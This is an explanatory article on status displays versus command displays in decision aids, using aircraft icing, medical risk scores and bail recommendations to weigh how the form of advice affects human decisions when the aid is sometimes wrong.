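# Status displays and command displays in automated decision aids

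## What status displays and command displays are

A decision aid is a system that helps a person decide what to do but leaves the action to that person. Examples include collision warnings in cockpits, risk calculators in hospitals, navigation apps and AI assistants. The operator is the person who uses the aid and then acts, such as a pilot, a clinician or someone typing a question to an assistant. A status display describes the situation, while a command display names the action to take. The two often use the same sensors and the same diagnosis, so a designer who can build one can usually build the other and has to choose which to give the operator. The choice matters largely because aids are sometimes wrong.

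Aircraft icing is the first example here because researchers have built both status displays and command displays for it. In one scenario, a commuter turboprop is on approach at night, in cloud, and collecting ice. The pilot lowers the flaps (the hinged panels at the back of the wing that allow slow flight), and the control column starts to shake.

Ordinary instruments give the pilot hints of icing but no diagnosis. Airspeed drops, the engines need more power to hold height, and the autopilot trims oddly. *Smart Icing Systems for Aircraft Icing Safety* (Bragg, Basar and colleagues, 2002) reports a survey in which 93% of 386 regional-airline pilots named visual checks as their main way of finding ice. But on most aircraft the pilot cannot see the tailplane, the small horizontal wing at the rear, and has to rely on feel. The pilots' association AOPA treats buffet, or shaking, in the airframe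 as a sign that the wing is stalling. NASA's *A Pilot's Guide to Inflight Icing* lists buffet in the control column among the signs of a stalling tail, along with lightened controls and difficulty trimming. The pilot has to tell these two kinds of shaking apart quickly, while close to the ground.

A status display shows at a glance that the ice is on the tailplane, but the pilot still has to remember what to do about it. A command display instead reads "raise the flaps, pull back", so the pilot can act without learning where the ice is.

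### Why the location of the ice matters

A display of the ice's location is useful because the two surfaces work differently, so ice on one calls for a different response from ice on the other.

A wing stalls when its angle to the oncoming air, called the angle of attack, is too steep and the flow separates from its upper surface. An iced wing stalls at a smaller angle, and so at a higher airspeed, than a clean one. Pilots recover by lowering the nose to reduce the angle, usually while adding power. If the flaps are out, pilots generally leave them out, because retracting them at a given speed increases the angle of attack.

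The tailplane works like an upside-down wing. On most aircraft the weight acts ahead of the wing's lift, so the nose tends to drop, and the tailplane holds it up by pushing the tail down. Its critical surface is therefore the lower one. Lowering the flaps deflects the air behind the wing downward, which steepens the angle at which that air meets the tailplane. Pitching the nose down also steepens this angle, so the movement that recovers a stalled wing brings an iced tail closer to stalling. For a tail stall, NASA prescribes pulling the yoke back, retracting the flaps to their previous setting, and maintaining or reducing thrust.

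The column and flaps therefore move in opposite directions in recovery from the two stalls. The guidance on power is less clear. NASA cautions that adding power usually raises airspeed and brings the tail closer to a stall, but AOPA's *Iced Up Tails* includes enough power for the conditions in its recovery steps, within the manufacturer's recommendations. The US Federal Aviation Administration's icing circular, *AC 91-74B* (2015), partly explains the discrepancy, because extra power makes a tail stall more likely in some designs but not in others. The circular describes the procedures for an ice-induced roll, which resemble wing-stall recovery, as "in some respects opposite" to those for a tail stall, and a stronger claim would probably not be justified.

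The two stalls also look alike from the cockpit, since the nose drops in both. A pilot who misidentifies the stall may make the upset much worse. AOPA's *Ice advice* describes a Piper Malibu whose nose pitched over when the pilot extended the flaps. The pilot retracted them and regained control. The wings had very little ice but the tail had half an inch, so someone looking only at the wings would have seen little sign of trouble.

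Tail stalls are rare. The FAA knows of none in cruise or with partly extended flaps, and considers that pilots of aircraft certified for icing after 1994 will not meet one if they follow the flight manual. It advises pilots to suspect the wing at any buffet unless they have just fully extended the flaps. That is a sensible rule for a pilot with no aid. An icing display helps mostly in the minority of cases where the rule is wrong.

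### The two forms and their neighbours

A status display reports the state of the world, measured or inferred, and names no action. Bragg and colleagues, for example, designed a system that uses the whole aircraft as an ice sensor. Software monitors changes in trim, in the response to the controls and in the forces on the control surfaces, and a neural network uses these to estimate how badly ice has degraded the aircraft. Such estimates can be wrong. In their simulations, the downdraft of a long atmospheric wave, 8 to 24 kilometres from crest to crest, could reduce an aircraft's performance in much the same way as ice. A status display that reads "ice on the tailplane" can therefore be wrong, just as a command display that reads "raise the flaps" can.

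A command display names the action to take. It contains or presupposes a diagnosis and adds a rule for choosing an action based on it. Bragg and colleagues describe the benefit as sparing the crew the mental step from diagnosis to action. "Directive" and "prescriptive" advice do the same thing in words.

One way to tell a status display from a command display is to consider what an operator who fully believes the message still has to decide. A status display leaves the operator to work out what to do, while a command display leaves only the choice to comply or refuse.

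Several designs fall between status displays and command displays or combine them. Suggestive guidance marks a range of acceptable or unacceptable actions and leaves the choice to the operator. The term comes from systems that keep drones clear of other aircraft. Wang, Wu and Monk's *Detect-and-Avoid Maneuver Planning* describes displays that colour in the headings and altitudes that would lead to a conflict, leaving the remote pilot to pick any heading or altitude outside the coloured bands. Directive guidance, by contrast, would offer a single manoeuvre. An unranked list of options also leaves the choice to the operator. If the machine ranks the list, the top entry is a recommendation, but the operator can still see the alternatives.

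An aid can also give status and command together, such as "ice on the tailplane: raise the flaps". Bragg and colleagues planned this for their cockpit, along with a continuously updated indication of the system's current reliability. A combined display lets the operator check the command against the status, if there is time to read both.

### The stages of automation

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, set out the most widely used framework for sorting these designs. It divides the work a machine might take over into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision, and carrying the decision out. Each stage can be automated a little or a lot, independently of the others.

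| Form | Illustrative message for tail ice | Furthest stage the machine reaches |
|---|---|---|
| Raw instruments | Falling airspeed, unusual trim | Acquiring information |
| Status display | "Ice on the tailplane" | Analysing information |
| Suggestive guidance | Larger flap settings marked in red | Selecting a decision, in part: it rules actions out |
| Ranked options | "1. Flaps back one setting. 2. Flaps fully up." | Selecting a decision, with alternatives on view |
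| Command display | "Raise the flaps" | Selecting a decision |
| Status plus command | "Ice on the tailplane: raise the flaps" | Selecting a decision, with the analysis on view |
| Automatic action | The flaps retract by themselves | Carrying the decision out |

The last row is for contrast. A machine that retracts the flaps on its own is not a decision aid, because it does not leave that action to the pilot.

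An older way of describing automation used a single ladder. Parasuraman and colleagues reproduce one with ten levels. At the lowest level the person does everything, and at the next the computer offers a full set of alternatives. On such a ladder, more automation always means less human control, according to a passage published by STS Roundtable. (Sheridan, who helped to devise the ladder, remarked in 2000 that people had taken the levels more seriously than expected.) A good status display does nearly all of the diagnosis and none of the choosing, a division of work that the four stages can describe but the ladder describes poorly.

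The ladder's underlying idea survives in the degree of automation, which is how much of the work a machine does, from sensing through diagnosis and choice to action. Moving from a status display to a command display raises the degree of automation by one stage. An experiment that compares the two therefore varies both the wording and the amount of work handed to the machine, and either could cause a difference in results.

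Delegating work to a decision aid can lead to automation bias, the tendency to follow the aid's output instead of checking other available evidence. A commission error is a wrong action taken because the aid advised it. Suppose the aid mistakes wing ice for tail ice and displays the command "raise the flaps, pull back". A pilot who complies, even though the airframe is shaking and the flaps have not moved in ten minutes, commits a commission error and deepens a wing stall. A false status display, "ice on the tailplane", could lead to the same action, but only if the pilot concluded that tail ice required it. Bragg and colleagues count automation bias among the chief concerns about both status and command displays. They also worry that a pilot who distrusts the system will ignore it when it is right. Appropriate reliance means following the aid when it is right and overriding it when it is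 wrong.

### What the distinction leaves out

Whether a message is a status message or a command does not depend on how certain it sounds, though people often confuse the two distinctions. A status message can be hesitant ("possible ice on the tailplane") or confident ("ice on the tailplane, certain"), and a command such as "raise the flaps" can also carry a probability. In the icing cockpit, the separate reliability display can show the same reading beside either kind of message.

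A message that names an action, such as "You might like to consider raising the flaps", is a command display however politely it is worded. A red panel that flashes "TAIL ICE" is still a status display, even though it is abrupt. This will matter for AI assistants, which give advice in full sentences and can easily soften it.

A third, separate question is whether the machine may act by itself. A system can combine status displays with autonomous action and issue no commands, so the three do not form a single scale with commands in the middle. The icing system of Bragg and colleagues would switch on the de-icing equipment automatically and notify the pilot that it had done so. In severe ice it would also restrict how far the pilot could manoeuvre the aircraft, again with a notice. These notices are status messages because they report what the machine has already done.

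### Hard cases

Some aircraft warn of an approaching stall with a synthetic voice that repeats "Stall, stall". The words describe a condition and name no action. But the FAA's *Stall Prevention and Recovery Training* (2017) recommends drilling airline pilots in one technique for both impending and full stalls, and the most important element of that technique is reducing the angle of attack. For pilots trained this way, the warning works as an order to push the controls forward. It seems best to call it a status display in form and a command in effect. The form still matters because the link between the words and the action comes from the pilot's training, and the pilot can in principle suspend it. Pilots need to do this in a tail stall, and NASA reminds them that recovery then requires pulling back, the opposite of what they have practised.

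A risk score can also function as a command when an institution requires a particular response to it. For example, a hospital program might display a patient's risk of sudden deterioration as 12%, which on its own is a status display. If hospital policy requires the nurse to call an emergency team at 10% or above, the score amounts to an instruction to call the team, even though that instruction appears only in the policy. Anyone comparing such a score with an explicit recommendation needs to know about the policy. Otherwise, they will see two commands producing similar behavior and may wrongly conclude that the form of the display makes no difference.

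In car navigation, a map with a dot for the car's position is a status display, and "turn left in 200 metres" is a command display. The type doesn't depend on whether the display uses pictures or words. A map with one route drawn on it in blue is also a command display, because a driver who accepts it has no route left to choose. A map that colours the congested roads red is closer to suggestive guidance.

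### Advice between people

Research on human advisers has produced a similar division. *How to give advice* (Jarrett, 2010), a summary of experiments by Reeshad Dalal and Silvia Bonaccio, lists four main kinds of advice: a recommendation for an option, a recommendation against one, information about the options, and help with how to decide, such as a points system for weighing the options. The experiments also included a fifth kind, sympathy over the difficulty of the choice. Information corresponds to a status display, and a recommendation for an option corresponds to a command display. A recommendation against an option works like suggestive guidance that marks a heading as unsafe. Help with how to decide has no obvious equivalent among the cockpit displays, since it supports the selecting stage without selecting anything.

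Dalal and Bonaccio gave hundreds of students fictional decisions, such as which job to apply for, and asked how satisfied they would be with each kind of advice from a friend. The students liked every kind but consistently preferred information. A second group, who imagined having asked an expert, also liked information most, but they especially welcomed recommendations for a particular option too, above all when investing an inheritance. These ratings of imagined advice don't show which kind leads to better decisions or, in particular, what happens when the adviser is mistaken.

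## Why the two forms should produce different decisions

A command leaves the operator with less to work out, but it also makes the aid's reasoning harder to check.

### What a command saves and what it hides

Recovery from a tail stall goes against ordinary stall training, so a pilot who correctly reads "ice on the tailplane" might still push forward out of habit. The command "raise the flaps, pull back" makes that mistake less likely and saves a second or two near the ground.

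But the command is harder to check. The shaking in the airframe, the last movement of the flaps and the look of the wings are relevant to whether to raise the flaps only because they are evidence of where the ice is. To check the command, a pilot therefore has to infer the diagnosis behind it and then compare that diagnosis with the evidence. A pilot who sees the message "ice on the tailplane" can compare it with the evidence directly.

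Commands should therefore do more good than status displays when the diagnosis is right and more harm when it is wrong. The prediction of more harm assumes that operators who are shown a diagnosis sometimes check it. If they have no time to check, or don't bother, a false status message leads to the same mistake as a false command.

### What an ideal decision maker would choose

Decision theory gives a more exact version of the case for status displays. Blackwell (1951), in *Comparison of Experiments*, studied when one source of evidence is better than another for everyone, whatever decision they face. QuantEcon's *Blackwell’s Theorem on Comparing Experiments*, an online lecture, gives the result in modern terms. Suppose someone could produce signal B from signal A by adding noise or throwing information away. Then every Bayesian decision maker does at least as well with A as with B. (A Bayesian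 decision maker updates probabilities correctly on the evidence and picks the action with the best expected result.)

A command computed from a status report fits this description, because the software applies a rule to the report and passes on only the resulting action. If two different reports trigger the same command, an operator who sees the reports can choose the best action for each, while an operator who sees only the command must choose one action for both. The best single choice can't beat the best pair of separate choices, and it may do worse. An ideal decision maker therefore never gains by receiving the command instead of the report. This remains true if the operator has other evidence, because the operator can combine that evidence with either message.

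The argument holds only if the software derives the command from the status report alone. If the software also uses airspeed and the display omits it, the command may carry information that the report lacks, and the theorem doesn't rank the two. The argument also applies only to replacing one message with the other. Adding a command to a status report doesn't harm an ideal decision maker, who can ignore it.

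An example with invented numbers shows what an operator can lose. An icing aid estimates the probability that ice is on the tail rather than the wing. It reads 70% half the time and 95% the other half. Both readings are above 50%, so a command display shows "raise the flaps" either way. The pilot notices that the airframe is shaking and that the flaps have not moved for ten minutes. This evidence, which the aid does not use, is four times as likely with wing ice as with tail ice.

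A pilot who sees the 70% reading should now put the chance of tail ice at 37% and recover from a wing stall. A pilot who sees 95% should put it at 83% and raise the flaps. With only the command, the pilot can't tell the two cases apart. The average chance of tail ice is 54%, so the best policy is to obey every time. When the pilot has this contrary evidence, obeying the command leads to the wrong recovery in 46% of cases, while using the readings leads to it in 30%. The pilot has the same evidence and reasons perfectly in both conditions. The error rates differ because the command doesn't show which diagnoses were uncertain.

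### Where commands can gain an advantage

Any advantage commands have over the reports behind them must come from limits of time, skill or attention that Blackwell's decision maker doesn't have. In a stall, time is the obvious limit. Skill matters because a report is only useful to someone who can interpret it. A passenger who had to land an aircraft would be better off with commands than with a full set of accurate instruments. *AI-Assisted Decision Making with Human Learning* (2025) models an algorithm that selects information for a person who then makes a prediction. The most informative selection isn't always the best one, because the person may misread it, so the algorithm has to balance how informative a selection is against how well the person can use it.

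Attention also complicates the case for status displays. Blackwell's decision maker receives a signal and acts, whereas real operators often decide how much further to look before acting. Chen, Lin and Huang (2026), in *Does AI Help or Harm?*, analyse this second situation mathematically, with a decision maker for whom each further piece of information takes attention.

In the main example, a doctor has to decide whether to treat a patient. There is a 10% chance that the patient's condition is severe, in which case treatment is worth 3 points, and a 30% chance that it is mild, in which case treatment is worth 1 point. There is a 60% chance that treatment is harmful, in which case it loses 3 points. Without AI, the doctor orders tests. The resulting decisions are worth 0.364 points on average, before subtracting 0.244 points for the tests.

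The doctor then gets an AI system that flags severe cases without error. The doctor treats the flagged patients at once. Treatment is twice as likely to harm the remaining patients as to help them, so the doctor doesn't treat them and doesn't find testing them worthwhile. The decisions are now worth 0.300, about 18% less than before, because patients with the mild condition no longer get a treatment that would have helped some of them. The doctor is still better off overall, having saved the whole cost of testing.

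The flag in this example is an accurate status message, so a status display can also make final decisions worse by discouraging further checks. Chen and colleagues prove that this can't happen in their model when there are only two possible states of the world, but it can with three. They also show that wherever a harmful signal exists, decisions can get worse before they get better as designers make the advice steadily more informative. Blackwell's result supports giving operators the report instead of the command, but it doesn't guarantee good outcomes when operators can stop checking. If the harm falls on someone else, such as a patient or a passenger, the effort the operator saved does little to make up for it.

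### When both forms carry the same information

In the icing example, the status display had an advantage because it showed percentages. If it had shown only "ice on the tailplane" at both readings, it would have carried the same information as the command. Many real status displays name only the condition, without percentages.

Suppose each state of the world requires exactly one action, no two states share an action, and the operator knows which action goes with which state. Wing ice, for example, always requires one recovery and tail ice another. "Ice on the tailplane" and "raise the flaps, pull back" then give the operator the same information, and an ideal decision maker would act identically after either. If real operators act differently, the form of the message must be the cause.

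The two forms could lead to different decisions partly because one takes more effort to translate into action. *Compatibility and Consistency in Display-Control Systems* (1992), a study in which people flew a simulated task while responding to analogue indicators, relates the choice between command and status aids to compatibility, or how naturally a display maps onto a response. For example, a status needle might move left when the aircraft has drifted left. This matches the pilot's picture of the situation, but the pilot has to steer right. A command needle would move right, in the same direction as the hand. Both needles carry the same information, but the status needle requires the pilot to work out which way to steer.

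The one-to-one case suggests a clean experiment on the effect of form, but the experimenter has to train every pilot until the link between state and action is automatic. A pilot who learned the tail-stall recovery in a classroom may still fail to recall it within two seconds, and for that pilot the command supplies knowledge that the status display doesn't. Without enough training, a result in favour of commands may only show that the pilots didn't know the procedure well.

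### Recommendations that are costly to ignore

Form could also matter because people treat a recommendation as a default. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, build an economic model of this. In the model, a judge has to jail or release a defendant, using private evidence from the courtroom and an algorithm's recommendation. The judge can err by jailing someone who would have behaved well, or by releasing someone who goes on to offend or fails to appear in court. The new assumption is that a mistake feels worse to the judge if it went against the recommendation.

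Suppose each mistaken release or jailing counts as a loss of 1. A judge with no recommendation should release anyone whose chance of misconduct is 50% or less. Now suppose the judge suffers an extra personal loss of 2 if a defendant released against a recommendation to jail then commits misconduct. After such a recommendation, the judge releases only defendants whose chance of misconduct is 25% or less. The judge already counts the recommendation as evidence when estimating that chance, so the lower cut-off is an additional effect. The judge therefore jails some people who, after weighing all the evidence, he or she thinks will probably behave well.

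McLaughlin and Spiess give a numerical example in which the judge's evidence and the algorithm's evidence are two independent numbers between 0 and 1, and the defendant offends if they add up to at least 1. With the costs above, the model gives these error rates:

| What the judge receives | Share of wrong decisions |
|---|---|
| No help | 25% |
| A recommendation, with no extra cost for defying it | 12.5% |
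| A recommendation, with an extra cost of 2 for wrongly releasing against it | 14.1% |
| The algorithm's own number, with no recommendation attached | 0% |

In this example, the recommendation helps a good deal even with the extra penalty, and it falls short of a perfect result mostly because it discards information. The penalty can matter much more in other cases. McLaughlin and Spiess prove that a recommendation can be worse than none if the penalty is high and the algorithm has much less information than the person.

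Bad results may weigh more heavily on people who depart from a recommendation, for two reasons. The first is institutional. A doctor who harms a patient after departing from recommended practice is easier to sue, and a manager who hires a poor employee against an algorithm's advice has a harder decision to justify. The second is loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains. If people take the recommended action as their reference point, they count any worse result from departing from it as a loss.

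A status display can have the same problem, because a doctor may read a high risk score as advice to order a test. But in this model, if the score is already visible, adding an explicit recommendation based on it can only distort decisions. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that algorithms should withhold advice when their predictions are least certain. They also note an exception to their general result, which is that pressure to follow the recommendation may improve decisions if the operator's priorities were wrong from the designer's point of view.

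A change in Kentucky's bail law came close to testing the effect of adding a recommendation to a score. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied about 131,000 bail decisions made in the state from 2011 to 2013. Judges could already learn whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, a new law recommended release without money bail for everyone rated low or moderate. The state calculated the ratings as before, so the recommendation gave no new information about the defendant to a judge who already knew the rating.

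Release without money bail rose by about 50% among low-risk and moderate-risk cases. Part of that rise may have occurred because the law also required judges to consider the ratings, which had been optional. Albright estimates that judges were already using them in about 80% of cases. After allowing for the remaining cases, Albright attributes an increase of 30–40% to the recommendation itself in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Judges could override the recommendation by giving a reason as brief as "flight risk".

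Albright explains the result by arguing that the recommendation let judges blame the law if a released defendant offended. This is close to McLaughlin and Spiess's mechanism, except that here following the advice reduces the penalty for a mistake, whereas in their model defying it increases the penalty. The result is good evidence that a recommendation can change decisions without adding facts about the case. It is weaker evidence about wording alone, because judges also learned from the law what the legislature wanted, and those who respected its wishes had a reason to change their decisions even if they weren't worried about blame.

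### The break-even reliability

These arguments suggest that commands help more than status displays when the aid is right and hurt more when it is wrong, so the better form depends partly on how often the aid is right. A simple calculation gives the accuracy at which the two forms are equally good.

Let p be the aid's reliability, the share of cases in which its output is correct. Let c be the expected loss when the aid is correct and w the expected loss when it is wrong, with a subscript S for the status display and C for the command display. A loss could be metres of height lost in a stall, or any other measure of harm. Some loss remains even when the aid is correct, because operators are slow or make mistakes of their own. The average losses are:

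- Status display: p × c_S + (1 − p) × w_S
- Command display: p × c_C + (1 − p) × w_C

The command is better when its average loss is lower. Collecting the terms gives:

(1 − p) × (w_C − w_S) < p × (c_S − c_C)

The left side is the extra harm from wrong commands, weighted by how often the aid is wrong. The right side is the benefit of correct commands, weighted by how often it is right. Solving for p gives the break-even condition:

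**p > (w_C − w_S) / [(w_C − w_S) + (c_S − c_C)]**

The formula assumes that c_S is greater than c_C, meaning a correct command is more helpful than a correct status message, and that w_C is greater than w_S, meaning a wrong command does more damage than a wrong status message. If only the first holds, the command display is better at every reliability above zero. If only the second holds, the status display is better at every reliability below 100%. The formula also assumes that both displays use the same diagnosis and are therefore right equally often.

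With invented losses of c_S = 14, c_C = 8, w_S = 40 and w_C = 58, a correct command reduces the loss by 6 points relative to a status display, and a wrong one increases it by 18. The break-even reliability is therefore 18 / (18 + 6) = 0.75, or three correct commands for each wrong one.

| Reliability | Average loss, status display | Average loss, command display |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 24.4 | 28.0 |
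| 75% | 20.5 | 20.5 |
| 90% | 16.6 | 13.0 |
| 99% | 14.3 | 8.5 |

Having no aid is also an option. If the baseline, meaning the average loss of comparable operators without the aid, is 22 points, then providing neither display is best when reliability is below about 69%, the status display is best from 69% to 75%, and the command display is best above 75%.

Sarter and colleagues are more cautious. In *Supporting Decision Making and Action Selection under Time Pressure and Uncertainty*, they compared the two forms in an icing simulator and suggested that status displays may be preferable in high-risk work "unless perfect reliability" is a safe assumption. The formula supports this rule only in extreme cases. If a wrong command lost 594 points more than a wrong status message, and a correct command still saved 6, the break-even point would be 99%. Losses like that are plausible where a wrong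 command kills people and a correct one saves a few seconds. Where the stakes are more even, waiting for perfect reliability would sacrifice the benefit of correct commands.

The choice between a status and a command display should depend on the reliability of the particular message, which may be far lower than the aid's overall reliability. Suppose an aid correctly locates the ice in 95% of icing stalls, whether the ice is on the wing or the tail, but only one icing stall in fifty involves the tail. Its diagnoses of tail ice will be right only about 28% of the time, because misread wing stalls will outnumber true tail stalls. A designer might then use a command for the common wing stall and a status message for the rare tail stall, even though pilots need more help with the tail-stall recovery.

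The losses may also change with the aid's reliability. If operators learn that an aid is nearly always right, they may stop checking it, and each remaining mistake then does more damage. A break-even point measured with an unreliable aid may therefore be too low for a reliable one.

### Who makes the value judgement

Someone also has to decide how bad each loss is. In a stall this is easy, because everyone aboard wants the aircraft to keep flying. In medicine, hiring and criminal justice, people disagree about what counts as a loss and how much it matters. This gives a further argument for status displays, which would apply even to an aid whose diagnosis was never wrong. Most of its premises appear in Zeiser (2024), in *Owning Decisions*, a philosophical paper about responsibility for decisions made with AI:

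1. To recommend an action, a system needs an aim, a view of which means are acceptable and a way to weigh costs and side effects.
2. The facts of the case do not settle these matters, which are value judgements.
3. A decision should reflect value judgements that the person making it holds or has knowingly accepted.
4. An operator who follows a recommendation without understanding its value judgements may act on values that he or she has never accepted.
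5. So where people reasonably disagree about values, an aid should describe the situation and leave the choice of action to the operator.

Zeiser gives the example of an AI system that classifies a mole as potentially cancerous. A patient and doctor who believe the classification could remove the mole, monitor it or leave it alone, depending on how they weigh the risk against the treatment. If the system instead displayed "Remove the mole", it would make that choice for them. The Kentucky law is a real example. It recommended lenient bail for every score below 14, but Albright calculates that a cut-off of 4 would have matched what judges were already doing. Both cut-offs are compatible with the same predictions, and the choice between them depends on how one weighs liberty against the risk of misconduct.

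The third premise is the most doubtful. Legislatures sometimes issue guidance because they don't want each judge to apply personal values, and a doctor's decision should often reflect the patient's values more than the doctor's. The conclusion also doesn't follow from the premises alone, because description is only one of the remedies Zeiser considers. A system could instead let operators adjust the values behind its recommendations, or disclose those values so that operators can accept or reject them. Disclosure is difficult for a system that learned to recommend treatments by imitating past doctors, because the values behind those doctors' decisions may be unknown.

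Zeiser also raises the deeper objection that descriptions contain value judgements too. Designers choose what to measure, which data to collect and which errors to tolerate. Zeiser cites a study of commercial software that classified gender from photographs but made no recommendations. The software made the most errors on women with darker skin, largely because of unrepresentative training data. Setting a threshold also requires a value judgement. A system might label a mole "potentially cancerous" at a 5% chance of cancer or at 50%, and the right threshold depends on how much worse it is to miss a cancer than to alarm a healthy patient.

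The objection is correct, but much of the argument still holds. A recommendation based on a description includes all of the description's value judgements, plus others about what to do. The objection is strongest against bare labels, because "potentially cancerous" can hide a threshold as completely as "remove the mole" does. A display that reads "12% chance of cancer" lets the doctor and patient apply their own threshold, although they still rely on the designers' choice of data.

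## Direct comparisons in aircraft identification and in-flight icing

Two experiments, published in 1990 and 2001, directly tested the predictions about status and command displays. In each, some people had a status display, others had a command display and others had no aid, and the aid was sometimes wrong.

### Identifying aircraft

Crocoll and Coury (1990), in *Status or Recommendation*, asked 32 people to identify aircraft. One group worked without an aid, one received status information, one received a recommendation and one received both. All three aids saved time. When the aid was wrong, it did the least harm to the group that received only status information.

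A wrong aid did more harm to the people who saw both the status information and a recommendation than to those who saw the status information alone. This is the most useful result for designers, because showing the diagnosis next to a command is an obvious way to try to make the command safer. The group with both forms had all the information that the status-only group had and could ignore the recommendation, so an ideal decision maker would have done equally well in either group. The recommendation seems to have changed how people used the status information, much as Kentucky's judges changed their bail decisions when the law attached a recommendation to a rating they already had. However, the groups averaged only eight people each, so this comparison depends on about sixteen people.

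The result is still plausible, because the status and the command in a combined display usually come from the same diagnosis, so a wrong diagnosis makes both wrong. If an icing aid mistakes wing ice for tail ice, the display shows "ice on the tailplane: raise the flaps". The command follows correctly from the status, so a pilot who compares them finds no inconsistency. To catch the error, the pilot has to compare the status with evidence outside the display, such as the feel of the shaking, and has less reason to look for that evidence when the display already gives an action to take.

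Giving people status information earlier might help. In *Beyond Recommendations*, Zhang and colleagues (2024) studied 32 professional pilots choosing where to land after a change of plan. One form of support recommended an airport and then helped the pilot evaluate that recommendation. The other, called continuous support, helped pilots evaluate the surrounding airports as they went along. Pilots decided faster when they had continuous support and recommendations together. A pilot who already knows the condition of nearby airports can judge a recommendation quickly. Bragg and colleagues planned a trend display showing how icing had developed over time, which could similarly prepare a pilot to judge a recommendation.

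### The icing experiment

Sarter and Schroeder ran their experiment as part of the icing project that Bragg and colleagues describe. They randomly assigned 27 commercial pilots to three groups of nine. The status group had a display showing where the ice was, the command group had one showing how to respond, and the baseline group had neither. Each pilot flew 20 instrument approaches in a moving-base simulator that reproduced the shaking of the airframe or the control column. Eight approaches had wing ice, eight had tail ice and four had no ice.

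The displays were right 70% of the time. Sarter and Schroeder also varied how familiar the icing condition was, when the icing began, and whether the autopilot was on. An autopilot corrects for the effects of ice as they develop, which hides them from the pilot. Bragg and colleagues think this has contributed to many accidents.

Both displays helped pilots handle the icing when the information was accurate, but left them worse off than the baseline group when it was inaccurate. The harm was particularly large with command displays, as the theory predicts, and when the icing condition was unfamiliar.

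The unfamiliar condition was presumably tail ice, which few pilots have experienced. If so, pilots' habits may explain part of the extra damage. When the display wrongly indicates wing ice and the ice is actually on the tail, the message matches ordinary stall training, so nothing prompts the pilot to look again. The opposite error, indicating tail ice when the ice is on the wing, contradicts that training, and a pilot may hesitate long enough to check the message. Wrong advice would then be most dangerous when it matches what the operator already planned to do.

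### How often the aid has to be right

Bragg and colleagues report that pilots in this experiment stalled in 30.00% of approaches at baseline, 18.08% with accurate information and 88.89% with inaccurate information. Accurate messages therefore prevented about 12 stalls per 100 approaches and inaccurate ones caused about 59, so one inaccurate message cancelled the benefit of about five accurate ones.

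At the experiment's reliability of 70%, the average stall rate with the aid would be:

0.70 × 18.08% + 0.30 × 88.89% = 39.3%

This is worse than the 30% rate without an aid. The aid breaks even when its average stall rate equals the baseline, which happens at a reliability of:

(88.89 − 30.00) / (88.89 − 18.08) = 0.83

| Reliability of the aid | Average stall rate with the aid | Change from the 30% baseline |
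|---|---|---|
| 60% | 46.4% | 16.4 points worse |
| 70% | 39.3% | 9.3 points worse |
| 83% | 30.1% | About equal |
| 90% | 25.2% | 4.8 points better |
| 95% | 21.6% | 8.4 points better |
| 99% | 18.8% | 11.2 points better |

The calculation assumes that the three rates come from comparable approaches, and that wrong messages were no more common on difficult approaches than on easy ones. It also assumes that a more reliable aid would not change how pilots respond to right and wrong messages. It probably would, since people who trust an aid more tend to check it less. But pilots with wrong information already stalled nearly every time, so less checking could not raise their stall rate much. Even if every wrong message led to a stall, the break-even reliability would rise only to 85%. Greater trust could also lower the break-even reliability. If pilots responded so promptly to accurate messages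 that they never stalled, and every wrong message still caused a stall, the aid would break even at 70%.

Pilots seem to have followed the aid more than they should have. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting*, a paper on cockpit traffic displays, similarly reports from earlier research that people may keep depending on a diagnostic aid when its reliability falls below about 75%, even though they would do better to ignore it. The icing aid was just below that level, and on these figures the pilots would have done better without it.

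The stall rates also allow a rough estimate of how many pilots followed wrong messages. Suppose that pilots who chose the right recovery despite a wrong message stalled no more often than pilots with accurate information, who stalled at most 18% of the time. Then at least 86% of the pilots with wrong information must have chosen the wrong recovery to produce the 89% stall rate. The true share could be lower if some pilots noticed the conflict, hesitated and stalled before deciding. The bad advice would still have contributed to those stalls, but not through automation bias.

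### Status against command

These stall rates show how much inaccurate information hurt performance, but they don't directly compare the two displays. Bragg and colleagues' chart has one bar for accurate information and one for inaccurate information, and it doesn't indicate whether the bars combine the status and command groups. If each pilot saw six wrong messages in 20 approaches, the 88.89% figure could represent either 48 stalls in 54 approaches by one group or 96 in 108 by both.

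If the bars weight the two groups equally, the displays' stall rates could have differed by at most 22 points. Even if the command group stalled on every approach with wrong information, the status group must have stalled on about 78% of its own to produce the 88.89% average. Both rates were therefore far above the 30% baseline, and on this reading a status display offered only limited protection against a wrong diagnosis. If the bar for inaccurate information shows only the command group, the status display may have been much safer.

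The 22-point limit also helps in judging Sarter and Schroeder's advice to prefer status displays in high-risk work unless the aid is perfectly reliable. The break-even reliability also depends on how many more stalls a correct command prevents than a correct status message does. Even with the full 22-point gap, the command display is better above a reliability of about 82% if a correct command prevents 5 more stalls per 100 approaches, and above about 96% if it prevents 1 more. The status display is better at every reliability short of 100% only if a correct command has no advantage. Sarter and Schroeder's summary of their results comes close to this last case, because they credit accurate information from either display with better handling and mention no extra benefit from commands.

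Bragg and colleagues, including Sarter, give different advice in their account of the same experiment. They suggest that command displays may be better when a pilot must respond immediately to a problem "such as a stall", even if the command is sometimes wrong. They prefer status displays when a wrong action would have very severe consequences or when the pilot has more time. This advice conflicts for a stall on approach, which is both urgent and dangerous.

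The advice to use commands in urgent situations also needs evidence that commands are faster. Bragg and colleagues reasonably argue that a command saves the crew the step from diagnosis to action, but they report no response times for either display, so the speed advantage is only inferred. Crocoll and Coury found that a recommendation saved time compared with no aid, but so did status information.

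### How far the icing results generalise

Sarter and Schroeder tested commercial pilots on a realistic task in a simulator, which is unusual in this field. Onnasch, Wickens and colleagues (2014), in *Human Performance Consequences of Stages and Levels of Automation*, combined the results of 18 experiments on automation, including this one. Jamieson and Skraaning point out that only four of the 18 had any participants who weren't students, and they doubt that the combined results apply to complex workplaces. Sarter and Schroeder's experiment is one of the four.

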